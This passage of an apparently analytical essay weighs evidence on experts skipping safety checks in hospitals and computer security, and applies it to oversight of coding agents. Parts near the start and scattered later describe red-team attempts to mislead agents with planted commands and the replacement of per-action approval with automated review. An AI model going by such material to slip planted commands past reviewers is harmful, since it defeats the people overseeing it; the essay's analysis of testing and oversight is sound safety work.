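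Rehberger's account is closer to Feynman's Russian roulette than to what Vaughan found in NASA's archives. To establish Vaughan's version, a researcher would need internal company records that show which failures the engineers noticed, how they analyzed them and whether they then changed the standard. An outsider can see only that the company has loosened its controls, and it might have done so because of good tests.

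Willison had forecast "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. On August 8, he discussed Anthropic's decision to make automated review the default in Claude Code. Almost everyone at the company already worked that way, according to Cat Wu, an Anthropic employee. Willison agreed that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it could withstand attacks. He said he would dearly like his forecast to be proved wrong by the end of the year. As of early December, no coding agent failure appears to have become the disaster he had forecast.

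That is only mildly reassuring. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger was lost, and O-ring damage first appeared on the second flight. Willison also didn't say how serious an incident must be to count as such a disaster, so people could disagree about whether a moderately serious one had fulfilled the forecast.

Anthropic has more evidence than a quiet year. It hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to mislead its agents across 72 scenarios. None succeeded against three of its models with automated review on. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. But if repeated attempts at one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 72 scenarios are the better count, and they rule out only rates above about 4%. Real attackers can also invent scenarios that the testers did not. Thiokol's engineers also had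 test results, including one in which a ring sealed with more material missing than they thought erosion could remove. But cold stiffened the rings, and that test had not covered a launch near freezing.

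## Audits and trials of medical practice

Hospitals record what happens to patients whether or not staff followed a procedure, so researchers can compare outcomes with and without a check and sometimes show whether experienced staff were right to skip it. This is harder in aviation, where investigators usually don't hear about it when pilots skip a check and land safely.

### Steps that doctors knew and skipped

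A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood through it, and in the early 2000s such infections killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States. Doctors already had good evidence for the main precautions, including washing their hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine and using full sterile coverings.

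*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes a surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Doctors there must have known the precautions against these infections, because the hospital required everyone who inserted catheters to take an online course and pass a test. The unit had also put all the equipment on one cart, so that doctors no longer had to collect it from eight places. Nurses then secretly watched 26 procedures over two weeks and found that doctors followed all the guidelines in only 62% of them.

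The unit next told the doctors about the nurses' checklist and let nurses stop any non-emergency procedure if they saw a violation. In the first month, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 procedures (32%), not much below the 38% that had a violation when the doctors did not know anyone was checking. The numbers are too small to rule out some improvement, but the checklist may have worked mainly by having a second person catch the omissions.

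Infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. (A catheter-day is one patient having a catheter for one day.) In a second unit, which received only the training, they fell from 5.7 to 1.6. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives 7.2 per 1,000, but this estimate is rough. The second unit had about 870 catheter-days per quarter, so its infections fell from about five per quarter to one or two. A quarter with no infections in about 1,000 catheter-days rules out only rates above about 3 per 1,000, by the rule of three.

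Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, tried the same approach in 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, although infections were still occurring. A typical unit had about 450 catheter-days per quarter, so at a true rate of 1.4 per 1,000 it would have no infections in 53% of quarters, enough to make the median zero.

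Pronovost and colleagues did not measure how often doctors followed the precautions, or which part of the program helped most. The units also introduced a broader safety program around the same time. Doctors may not have chosen to omit some of the precautions earlier, because only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits at the start. The researchers did not randomize which units started first, because every unit wanted to choose for itself. Later studies make it more likely that the program worked. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a randomized trial elsewhere found that infections fell faster in hospitals using the program than the existing downward trend would explain.

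Doctors were therefore probably wrong to skip the precautions, at least when taken as a group, but they would have had trouble learning this from their own patients. Suppose skipping a step raises the risk of infection from 3% to 6%, and a doctor who inserts 50 catheters a year skips a step in 19 of them. This causes about one extra infection every two years. It appears days later, and nobody can tell it apart from the infections that would have happened anyway.

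### A checklist for surgery

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of it in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Within weeks, Britain's health service began introducing the checklist nationwide.

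In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with a three-month period afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
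|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Complications among children having surgery there also stayed about the same, at 4.08% before and 4.12% after. Yet Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist summarized Harvard patient safety researcher Lucian Leape's editorial on the Ontario study in the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for those whose teams did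 not use it at all.

These Dutch figures seem to show that the checklist saves lives when teams complete it, but Urbach and colleagues warn that selection probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the checklist has no effect, and a hospital has 200 urgent patients, of whom 10% die, and 800 routine patients, of whom 1% die. Teams complete the checklist for 40 of the urgent patients and 400 of the routine ones. Of these 440 patients, 8 die (1.8%), compared with 20 of the other 560 (3.6%). Completing the checklist seems to halve the death rate only because teams are more likely to complete it for routine patients.

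Hospitals may also have used the checklist honestly but introduced it poorly. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with team training or with a much broader safety system. Ontario did not require formal team training. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special program or education to introduce the checklist. If poor introduction explains the result, most of these efforts must have been too weak.

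Changes over time are a less convincing explanation for the Ontario result. Surgical outcomes tend to improve, which would have made the checklist look better than it was. To hide a real benefit, something else must have made surgery more dangerous in the same months. Urbach and colleagues knew of no other province-wide program to improve surgery during the study. Gradual improvement could have added a little to the benefit in the eight hospitals, but it could hardly have halved deaths within a year. The Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they think someone is watching, could have contributed more, because staff there knew about the study.

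The checklist may also help less than the early studies suggested. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting it and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance. If hospitals that improve are more likely to publish their results, the published studies will exaggerate the benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one with mixed results. After an American program that combined a checklist with team training, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while those after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%. The rise could have been due to chance, and overall deaths hardly changed.

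The checklist may still be useful despite the Ontario result. The margin of error for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out a benefit as large as in the eight hospitals but not a smaller one that still matters. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, the checklist prevented about one death in every 1,700 operations. If going through it takes two minutes, that is about 56 hours of operating-room time per life saved, which most people would consider worthwhile.

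Randomized evidence also suggests some benefit. In a trial that Arvid Haugen and colleagues published in 2015, five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order. The researchers could then compare specialties that had started with those that had not, which helps separate the checklist's effect from changes over time. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been due to chance. The trial could not rule out a Hawthorne effect, since staff knew when they were using the checklist.

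More recent reviews have not resolved the disagreement. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, published in October 2024, covers 13 studies, the largest of which is the Ontario study. None is randomized or later than 2021. A reasonable conclusion is that the checklist probably helps teams that use it seriously, though by less than the first study suggested, and that requiring hospitals to report its use does not ensure serious use.

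*Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, an audit report, notes that in earlier work the most common barrier to using the checklist was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors. Those doctors could reasonably defend their resistance by saying that reciting the items had little measurable effect in Ontario. But if the items help mainly when the whole team takes part, their refusal may be one reason the checklist achieved so little.

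### What staff do when nobody is watching

Learning from practice requires first finding out what people do. Ontario's records show surgical checklist use near 100%, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that observers in operating rooms found incomplete compliance, which varied by surgical specialty. Observers also miss normal practice if people behave differently when watched. Researchers can measure this change for hand washing because electronic dispensers keep counting uses after the observer leaves.

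Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, used such dispensers in an intensive care unit at a German teaching hospital. On ten mornings, a trained student openly watched the staff in two rooms and found that they disinfected their hands 70% of the times WHO guidance calls for it. During these sessions, staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour, compared with 2.6 times in the same rooms on other days. As soon as the student left, use returned to its usual level.

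Rahe and colleagues put the difference in dispenser use at 24%, and so estimate that staff followed the guidance 53% of the time when unobserved. But 2.6 is a third less than 3.9, so their counts imply about 47%. Both estimates assume that staff needed to disinfect their hands equally often on the days without an observer. Over the years, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit. The unit's rate could therefore be from under 50% to 85%, depending on who was watching.

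A Brazilian study suggests that faulty equipment does not fully explain the gap. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that when people and an electronic system monitored the same unit at the same time, the people recorded 64.7% compliance and the system 70.6%. When no human observer was present, the system recorded 40.3%. Part of that drop could be due to the time of day, since the system also ran at night.

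The effect can also be very local. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) describes a hospital that tracked both its dispensers and its auditors. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for those out of sight. Just before the auditors arrived, staff had used the dispensers in the first group 1.50 times an hour. Use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. Staff may already have been washing their hands there whenever they thought it mattered, or they may not have noticed the auditor from inside.

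Staff sometimes warn each other about observers. An infection specialist interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse going into a room full of colleagues to tell them, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands."

Rahe and colleagues conclude that more training is unlikely to help, because staff evidently know what to do and do it when someone is watching. That seems right, but the evidence doesn't show why they stop when no one is watching. Nurses who consider an extra wash pointless would still do it in front of an auditor to avoid trouble, and so would nurses who consider it important but are in a hurry. To tell skill from complacency, researchers would need to know whether the washes staff skip when unobserved include important ones, such as before handling a catheter.

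A regulator who wants to learn from experienced people should use records of what they do unobserved, since those records show the habits they have formed. Those habits are still not evidence of what is safe. What people do in front of an auditor is also useful, because it shows how much they could do if they gave the task priority.

### Drug alerts, judged one at a time

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Over three years at one large American teaching hospital, doctors overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the rate was 88.5% across five types of alert.

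These rates resemble the 97% approval rate for coding agents' permission prompts and are just as hard to interpret by themselves. But drug researchers also had experts review individual cases. In Boston, two pharmacists separately judged 2,448 overrides using criteria they had set in advance, such as whether the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. They agreed on 92.1% of the cases and called 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Researchers made similar judgments for hospital inpatients in general and for outpatients. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarizes the outpatient study.

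| Share of overrides judged appropriate | Outpatients | Hospital inpatients | Boston intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types studied | 53% | About 60% | 81.6% |
| Allergy alerts | 92% | 96.5% | 89.1% for an exact match with a recorded allergy; 69.0% for potentially life-threatening ones |
| Kidney alerts | 12% | 2.2% | Mostly appropriate |

Doctors were nearly always right to override allergy alerts. Many of these alerts were for acetaminophen, a common painkiller, in patients whose recorded allergy was to a pill that combined it with another drug, such as oxycodone. Outside intensive care, doctors were nearly always wrong to override alerts about kidney function. A policy based on the average would be too strict about overriding allergy alerts and too lax about overriding kidney alerts.

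Clinicians can be wrong even when they say the alert is at fault. Reviewers examined overrides in one hospital's records for which the clinician had selected "inaccurate warning" as the reason. The clinician was justified in 40 of 48 cases involving allergies, but in none of the 15 involving drug interactions. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise.

A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would also be right most of the time. The detection rate, here the share of justified alerts that doctors act on, is therefore more informative than the share of overrides that were right.

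The inpatient figures give a rough upper limit on the share of justified alerts that doctors acted on. Out of 1,000 alerts, doctors accepted 267 and overrode 733, and about 40% of the overrides, or 293, were inappropriate. If every accepted alert was justified, there were 267 + 293 = 560 justified alerts, and doctors acted on 48% of them. If some accepted alerts were unnecessary, this share was lower. The same calculation for the Boston units gives at most about 41%, though the reviewers there looked at only certain kinds of override. The Boston doctors' overrides were more often appropriate, but this does not show that they caught more of the dangerous orders.

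The Boston doctors did distinguish between types of alert. They overrode about 97% of alerts about doses and kidney function, but only 2.3% of those about drugs to avoid in older patients. About half of the overridden kidney alerts that reviewers examined concerned potassium or magnesium and had little clinical importance. But 18 of the 21 older-patient overrides they examined were inappropriate. When doctors accept nearly every alert of one type, the few they override are worth reviewing.

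Providers who often override alerts can have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts at the highest rates, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a random sample of their overrides appropriate. A hospital that disciplined people for high override rates would therefore punish many sound decisions. The study did not sample other providers, so it cannot show whether the heaviest overriders had better or worse judgment than their colleagues.

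In the Boston study, separate reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' judgments also checked whether patients came to harm. A possible or definite harmful event followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This supports the pharmacists' judgments, but the link is probably weaker than it looks. Most of the events were possible rather than definite, and many were a long QT interval, an electrical sign that the heart is at risk of dangerous rhythms. The pharmacists had considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging the override. A patient who already had a long one was therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to be recorded as harmed, even if the new drug made no difference.

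One patient entered the hospital with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds; the study counted anything above 500 as harmful. A provider overrode an alert about adding the sedative trazodone to an HIV drug while the patient was also receiving another new drug for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Reviewers thought the override might have contributed but could not be sure.

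Most of the harm probably followed overrides that the pharmacists considered appropriate, because those were much more common. The two rates and the total of 56 events imply a share of roughly three quarters. The harm does not show that those overrides were mistakes, because a patient may need a drug despite its risks.

The software affected the doctors' behavior too. The Boston hospital had spent years adjusting its own system to avoid unnecessary alerts. After it switched to a commercial product in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and doctors overrode some types of alert more often. A high override rate may therefore be a reason to fix the alerts before blaming the doctors.

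Companies that make coding agents could review approvals in much the same way. Specialists would take a random sample of the actions that users approved and judge whether each approval was reasonable, given what the user could have known at the time. Other reviewers, unaware of these judgments, would check whether the actions caused damage. The companies should also sample refusals, which they need to calculate a detection rate, and report results separately for each kind of action, since users may judge file edits well but network requests badly.

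### Established practice on trial

Expert reviewers can also be wrong, especially if they share the beliefs of the people they are reviewing. Kidney alerts, for example, may be based on a guideline that nobody has tested. Randomized trials can check the standard itself by comparing patients who receive an established treatment with patients who don't. When a trial shows that an established treatment doesn't help or does harm, researchers call this a medical reversal.

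Vinay Prasad and colleagues looked for reversals in ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 2013, they reported that 363 articles had tested an established practice. Of these, 146 contradicted it, 138 supported it and 79 were inconclusive. So 40% of the tests contradicted established practice, as did about half of those with a clear result. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* later identified 396 reversals.

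Researchers are more likely to test practices that someone already doubts, so a 40% reversal rate among tested practices does not mean that 40% of medicine is useless. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 established practices, of which 100 do not work. If researchers test 40 of those 100 and 60 of the 900 that work, 40% of the tests will lead to a reversal, although only 10% of all practices are useless. Journals may add to the distortion, because editors may find reversals more interesting than confirmations. Practices that nobody questions can also be wrong, but we cannot tell from these figures how many are.

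The share also varies between fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers ten years of cancer trials in leading journals. Of the 495 trials that tested an established practice, 64 (about 13%) led to a reversal. The difference could mean that cancer doctors adopt better treatments, or that cancer researchers test practices that are less in doubt. For 41 of the 64, no later analysis had combined the trial with others on the same practice, so some of these reversals may not last.

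On medical advice, many people with type 2 diabetes regularly measured their own blood sugar even though they did not take insulin. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites this check as an example of a practice that turned out to be ineffective or harmful. A patient who stopped measuring might have looked careless to a doctor at the time, but was right to think the measurements unnecessary.

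Another reversal shows that experience can mislead doctors even when they get quick feedback. Doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress the extra heartbeats that some patients have after a heart attack. They could see on a monitor whether the extra beats had stopped, but not whether the patient would live longer. As with the catheter infections, one doctor would treat too few patients to notice a moderate rise in deaths, so only a large trial could show that the drugs were causing harm.

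These cases weaken the argument that a profession's common practice must be sound because so many trained people follow it, an argument that has also influenced malpractice law. They do not show that an individual doctor is free to ignore common practice, since that doctor also has no trial to support the decision and may have less experience to draw on than the profession does.

In *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) distinguish practices that good evidence has contradicted from those that nobody has properly tested. The distinction also matters for oversight rules, because Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is evidence against relying on per-action approval alone, but monitor-and-intervene remains unproven as a replacement.

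### Which tests could settle it

Doctors' departures from procedure turned out well mostly when the doctors could see the relevant facts at the time. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert may know that the patient took the same drug last week, which the software has missed. Someone who skips a catheter precaution has no such information about whether bacteria will enter the patient's blood. A useful first test is therefore to ask what the expert knows about this case that the procedure does not take into account. If the answer is nothing, the departure depends on a general belief that the check is unnecessary, and that belief needs evidence from many cases.

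Case review is usually the best way to examine the first kind of departure. It is fairly cheap, it can show which departures were sound, and reviewers do not have to wait for a death. However, it relies on the reviewers' standard being right. Randomized trials, if large enough, are better for testing general beliefs about a check.

A trial may need a very large number of patients to detect a fall in deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.5% to 0.8%, as in the eight-hospital study, it would need about 3,600 patients in each group. For the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% in Ontario, it would need about 295,000 in each group, and more still because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Many useful checks may bring benefits of the smaller size. A hospital that required proof of fewer deaths before keeping such a check would drop some that save lives.

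A trial can be made smaller by measuring an earlier step. For example, a hospital could turn off its duplicate-drug alerts for a random half of its doctors. Reviewers have judged 98% of inpatient overrides of these alerts appropriate, so the risk would be small, and pharmacists could still catch dangerous duplicates. The hospital would count the duplicates that reached each group's patients. It would also check whether doctors who saw fewer unnecessary alerts paid more attention to the kidney alerts, which they had nearly always been wrong to override.

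## Measurements of computer security habits

Researchers in computer security can often test a rule without endangering anyone, for example by trying to guess the passwords of closed accounts, whereas a hospital that turns off an alert to see what happens puts its patients at some risk. Browser makers can also measure how millions of people respond to a warning. Some of these measurements have shown that users were right to resist a rule, and others have shown that a common habit left them or other people exposed.

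### A minute a day against phishing

Phishing is fraud that uses a fake website or message to trick people into giving away a password. Standard advice is to check a site's address before logging in, since a fake might use "paypa1.com". Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that it is rational for people to ignore this and much other security advice.

Herley compared the time the advice takes with the time it could save. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and Herley assumed that each victim spends 10 hours, or 600 minutes, clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as the advice would save even if it prevented every case of phishing.

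Counting stolen money barely changes the comparison. Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million users. He valued people's time at $14.50 an hour, so 33 cents is worth another 1.4 minutes per user each year. The advice would still cost about 100 times what it could save, and banks usually refunded the stolen money.

Some people already read addresses, so the share of users who fall for phishing each year might be higher than 0.37% if nobody did. But that share would have to be about 61% for a minute of reading addresses a day to save as much time as it takes.

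The assumption of a minute a day is more questionable. Someone who glances at the address for two seconds before a weekly visit to the bank's website spends only 1.7 minutes a year doing so. That would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 78% of the expected 2.22 minutes of harm, so it is a close call. Herley's figures are a strong argument against asking people to study every address, but not against a quick look at the few that matter most.

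The calculation also covers people who mostly lose their own time, whereas an employee who gives away a work password may expose the employer and its customers. At the same 0.37% rate, spending a minute a day would pay off if each successful attack cost more than about 1,640 hours of work. Few cases of phishing cost that much, but a serious break-in at a company can.

Herley goes further and says that users understand the risks better than the people who advise them. The calculation doesn't establish this, because few users can have known how common phishing was, and someone who ignored all advice out of laziness would look just as wise. Herley acknowledges that nobody had data showing whether people who follow security advice fare better than people who don't. He could not estimate how many accounts most password rules might save.

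Using the same password on several sites looks worse now than it did when Herley wrote about it. He estimated that following the rule against it would mean managing 3.9 times as many passwords for what appeared to be a minor reduction in risk. Attackers now routinely try passwords stolen from one site on others. In 2023, they got into about 14,000 accounts this way at 23andMe, a genetic testing company. Because customers could share information with relatives, the attackers reached data on about 6.9 million people. The rule has also become much easier to follow with password managers, which create and store a different password for every site.

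### New passwords every three months

For decades, many organizations made people change their passwords regularly to lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. When guessing a password took months, a change might also come before the attacker finished.

Many users complied by making the smallest change the system would accept, such as changing the password "name1" to "name2". This habit was well known by 1999, but it did not show that the rule was wrong, because an organization could equally have concluded that its users needed more training.

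*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) measured how much protection regular password changes gave. The researchers obtained 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required users to choose a new password every three months. The university had stored the passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that nobody can easily unscramble. An attacker who steals hashes has to guess a password, scramble the guess in the same way and see whether the result matches.

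After several months of guessing, Zhang and colleagues had recovered about 60% of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they had recovered at least one password that the user later replaced. They then wrote a program that started from an old password and tried typical changes, such as raising a digit by one, replacing "!" with "@" or moving the numbers to the front. They used four fifths of the accounts to train the program on which changes to try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

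If the attacker had stolen the hashes and could guess without limit, the program found a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts, taking less than 3 seconds per account on average. Login pages usually allow only a few wrong guesses, but the program still succeeded in 17% of accounts with an average of fewer than five guesses. For users who had made such changes before, the success rate with unlimited guesses rose to 63%.

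These percentages leave out accounts for which the researchers recovered no usable password. If the program failed on all of those, its success rates across all 10,374 accounts would be about 31% and 13%, though a better program would find more passwords.

Requiring stronger passwords might not have solved the problem. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by estimated password strength, their program succeeded on 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next fifth, but on 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest fifths. They suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may not want to repeat the effort three months later.

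Forced changes therefore stopped the program in most accounts, so their predictability alone is not a decisive argument against the rule. Lorrie Cranor, chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, gave further arguments against it in a 2016 post. An attacker who has already been in an account may have installed software that records the next password too. Researchers at Carleton University showed mathematically that changing passwords only slightly slows an attacker who is guessing them, even when the new ones are well chosen.

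Suppose an attacker can try 10% of all possible passwords every three months. If the user never changes a randomly chosen password, the attacker has a 40% chance of finding it within a year. If the user picks a new random password every three months, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. System administrators can reduce the risk much more by choosing a slower method of scrambling passwords, which makes every guess take longer and requires no extra effort from users.

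The US standards agency NIST turned against forced password changes gradually. In 2009, it wrote that they helped against some kinds of password theft but not others, and often frustrated users. In 2017, it advised that systems "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes, because people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and then alter them in predictable ways. Schneier (2017), in *Changes in Password Best Practices*, welcomed the new guidance and called the old rules "failed attempts to fix the user". Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, changed the wording to "SHALL NOT", which turned the advice into a requirement. Systems must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

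The new standard only partly gives users what they want. It raised the minimum length to 15 characters for a password that is an account's only protection, but it leaves much of the work to the system, which must reject common or leaked passwords and limit wrong guesses.

Users' resistance gave researchers a reason to examine the rule forcing password changes, and the password-guessing experiments showed how often it failed. But Zhang and colleagues had no comparable system without forced changes, so they could not test whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords. Cranor noted in 2016 that nobody had yet run a controlled study of this. The experiments also do not show how many break-ins an organization would have after dropping the rule.

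Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals still believed it recommended regular password changes, seven years after NIST had advised against them. A regulator who had relied on those professionals would have kept the rule requiring regular changes.

### Approving a login to stop the noise

The 2025 standard treats another common habit as a danger. Many services ask for a second proof of identity after the password. In one version, the login page and the user's phone each show a code, and the user confirms on the phone that they match. NIST allowed this method in 2017, but its *Change Log* lists it among those the new edition forbids.

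Temoshok and colleagues explain that people were likely to approve requests without comparing the codes. Attackers who already had someone's password could keep sending requests until the person approved one to make them stop. In 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems in a similar way, using plain approval requests. A contractor refused them at first but eventually accepted one.

NIST kept the second proof but now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, for example by typing it in. People who are not trying to log in have no matching code to type, so they cannot approve an attacker's request by reflex.

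In both cases people followed the rule but defeated its purpose. NIST dropped forced password changes, which had led people to choose weaker passwords and alter them predictably. It kept the second proof of identity, which can still protect an account after someone has stolen the password, and changed the design so that people had to pay attention.

### How often people ignore browser warnings

Browsers warn people about sites known to spread harmful software or to be used for phishing. They also check a site's certificate, a digital document that shows whether the browser has reached the right site. If the certificate has expired, names another site or comes from an unknown issuer, the site's owner has usually made a mistake, but an attacker may be intercepting the connection.

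In 2013, researchers counted responses to about 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six cases. In earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox certificate warning. In one of those studies, 46% of participants later said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The hired testers who approved planted commands from a coding agent may have had similar reasons.

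The pattern in the table looks partly like skilled adaptation, because people were most willing to ignore the warnings that were most often wrong. Herley had written in 2009 that practically all certificate errors were false alarms, and that he knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. Attackers mostly avoided triggering these errors by building fake sites with no certificate.

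But people who probably knew more about computers, such as Linux users, were sometimes less careful. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 18.2% of warnings about harmful software, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. That may have been reasonable, since little harmful software targets Linux. But they also clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, and Linux gives no protection against phishing. In Chrome, however, Windows users were the most likely to click through warnings about harmful software.

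The researchers could not see which certificate warnings were real, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Even the click-through rates are hard to compare between browsers. Suppose a user turns back from one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its faulty certificate. Firefox could remember the user's decision about the second site and show only one warning there, while Chrome would show a warning on every visit. The same behavior would then produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

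### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Suppose a browser makes a million secure connections. An attacker intercepts one, and 1,000 others have faulty certificates, so the browser shows 1,001 warnings. The user would lose 10 hours by falling for the attack, or 2 minutes by giving up on a site. The average loss from ignoring a warning is 600/1,001 minutes, or about 36 seconds. This is less than 2 minutes, so the user is right to ignore all the warnings, even though that means ignoring the one about the attack.

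Now suppose that 900 of the faulty certificates get fixed. The average loss from ignoring a warning rises to 600/101 minutes, or almost 6 minutes, so it becomes worth turning back, even though the browser is no better at detecting attacks than before. Someone who formed the habit of ignoring warnings under the old conditions may not notice the change.

Certificate warnings were nearly always false, but in 2011 one pointed to a real attack. Someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false one for Google's sites. Attackers used it to intercept the connections of people in Iran, and investigators later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. Most browsers accepted the certificate, but Chrome checked it against a list of the issuers Google used and showed a warning. An Iranian user took the warning seriously and asked about it on a Google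 forum, which helped expose the attack.

Browser makers have since tried to cut false alarms. After a field experiment with six policies, Chrome began remembering for a week that a user had chosen to visit a site despite a certificate error. In 2017, Google researchers reported that more than half of the errors in a sample of over 300 million came from the user's computer or network, not the website. A computer's clock might be wrong, for example, or a hotel might require guests to sign in to its Wi-Fi. Chrome now explains some of these problems instead of suggesting an attack.

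It is hard to say how much attention people regained as a result. If a browser stops repeating warnings that a user has already decided to ignore, the share of ignored warnings falls even if nobody becomes more careful. Chrome also changed the design of its certificate warning in 2014 to make the safe choice more prominent. In a field experiment, this raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points, although the researchers failed in their main aim of helping people understand the warning. The new warning was no more accurate than the old one, so the layout had determined much of what people did.

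### What repetition does to attention

A person who ignores a warning may have decided, wisely or not, that it is probably false, or may have stopped noticing it and so made no decision. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting clicks, but Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and colleagues found a way to study the difference.

In a study published in 2015, researchers showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images dropped noticeably the second time people saw the same warning, and fell further with repetition. In a 2018 paper, they followed people over a five-day working week, using both a scanner and eye tracking. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight.

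This decline, called habituation, is a general response to repetition. People also habituate to harmless sights and sounds, which usually saves effort. A warning can therefore lose people's attention if they see it often enough, even when it is often right.

The researchers also tested warnings that changed their appearance each time they were shown, and attention to these fell much less. In a three-week field experiment with warnings about what phone apps could do, people installing apps heeded the usual warnings less and less, but kept heeding the changing ones at a much higher rate. A warning's color or layout does not affect how likely it is to be true, so a new design should have made little difference if people had ignored the ordinary warnings only because they judged the risk to be low.

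Habituation may not be the main problem with today's browser warnings, however. In 2018, Robert Reeder and colleagues published a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just responded to a real warning. The users gave many different reasons for their responses, such as trusting the site or having visited it before, and the researchers found no dominant failure such as habituation. The survey does not rule out habituation, because people may not be able to report that they failed to notice something. Browser warnings are also fairly rare for most people, while someone supervising a coding agent may see hundreds of permission prompts in a session.

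### Developers who store passwords unprotected

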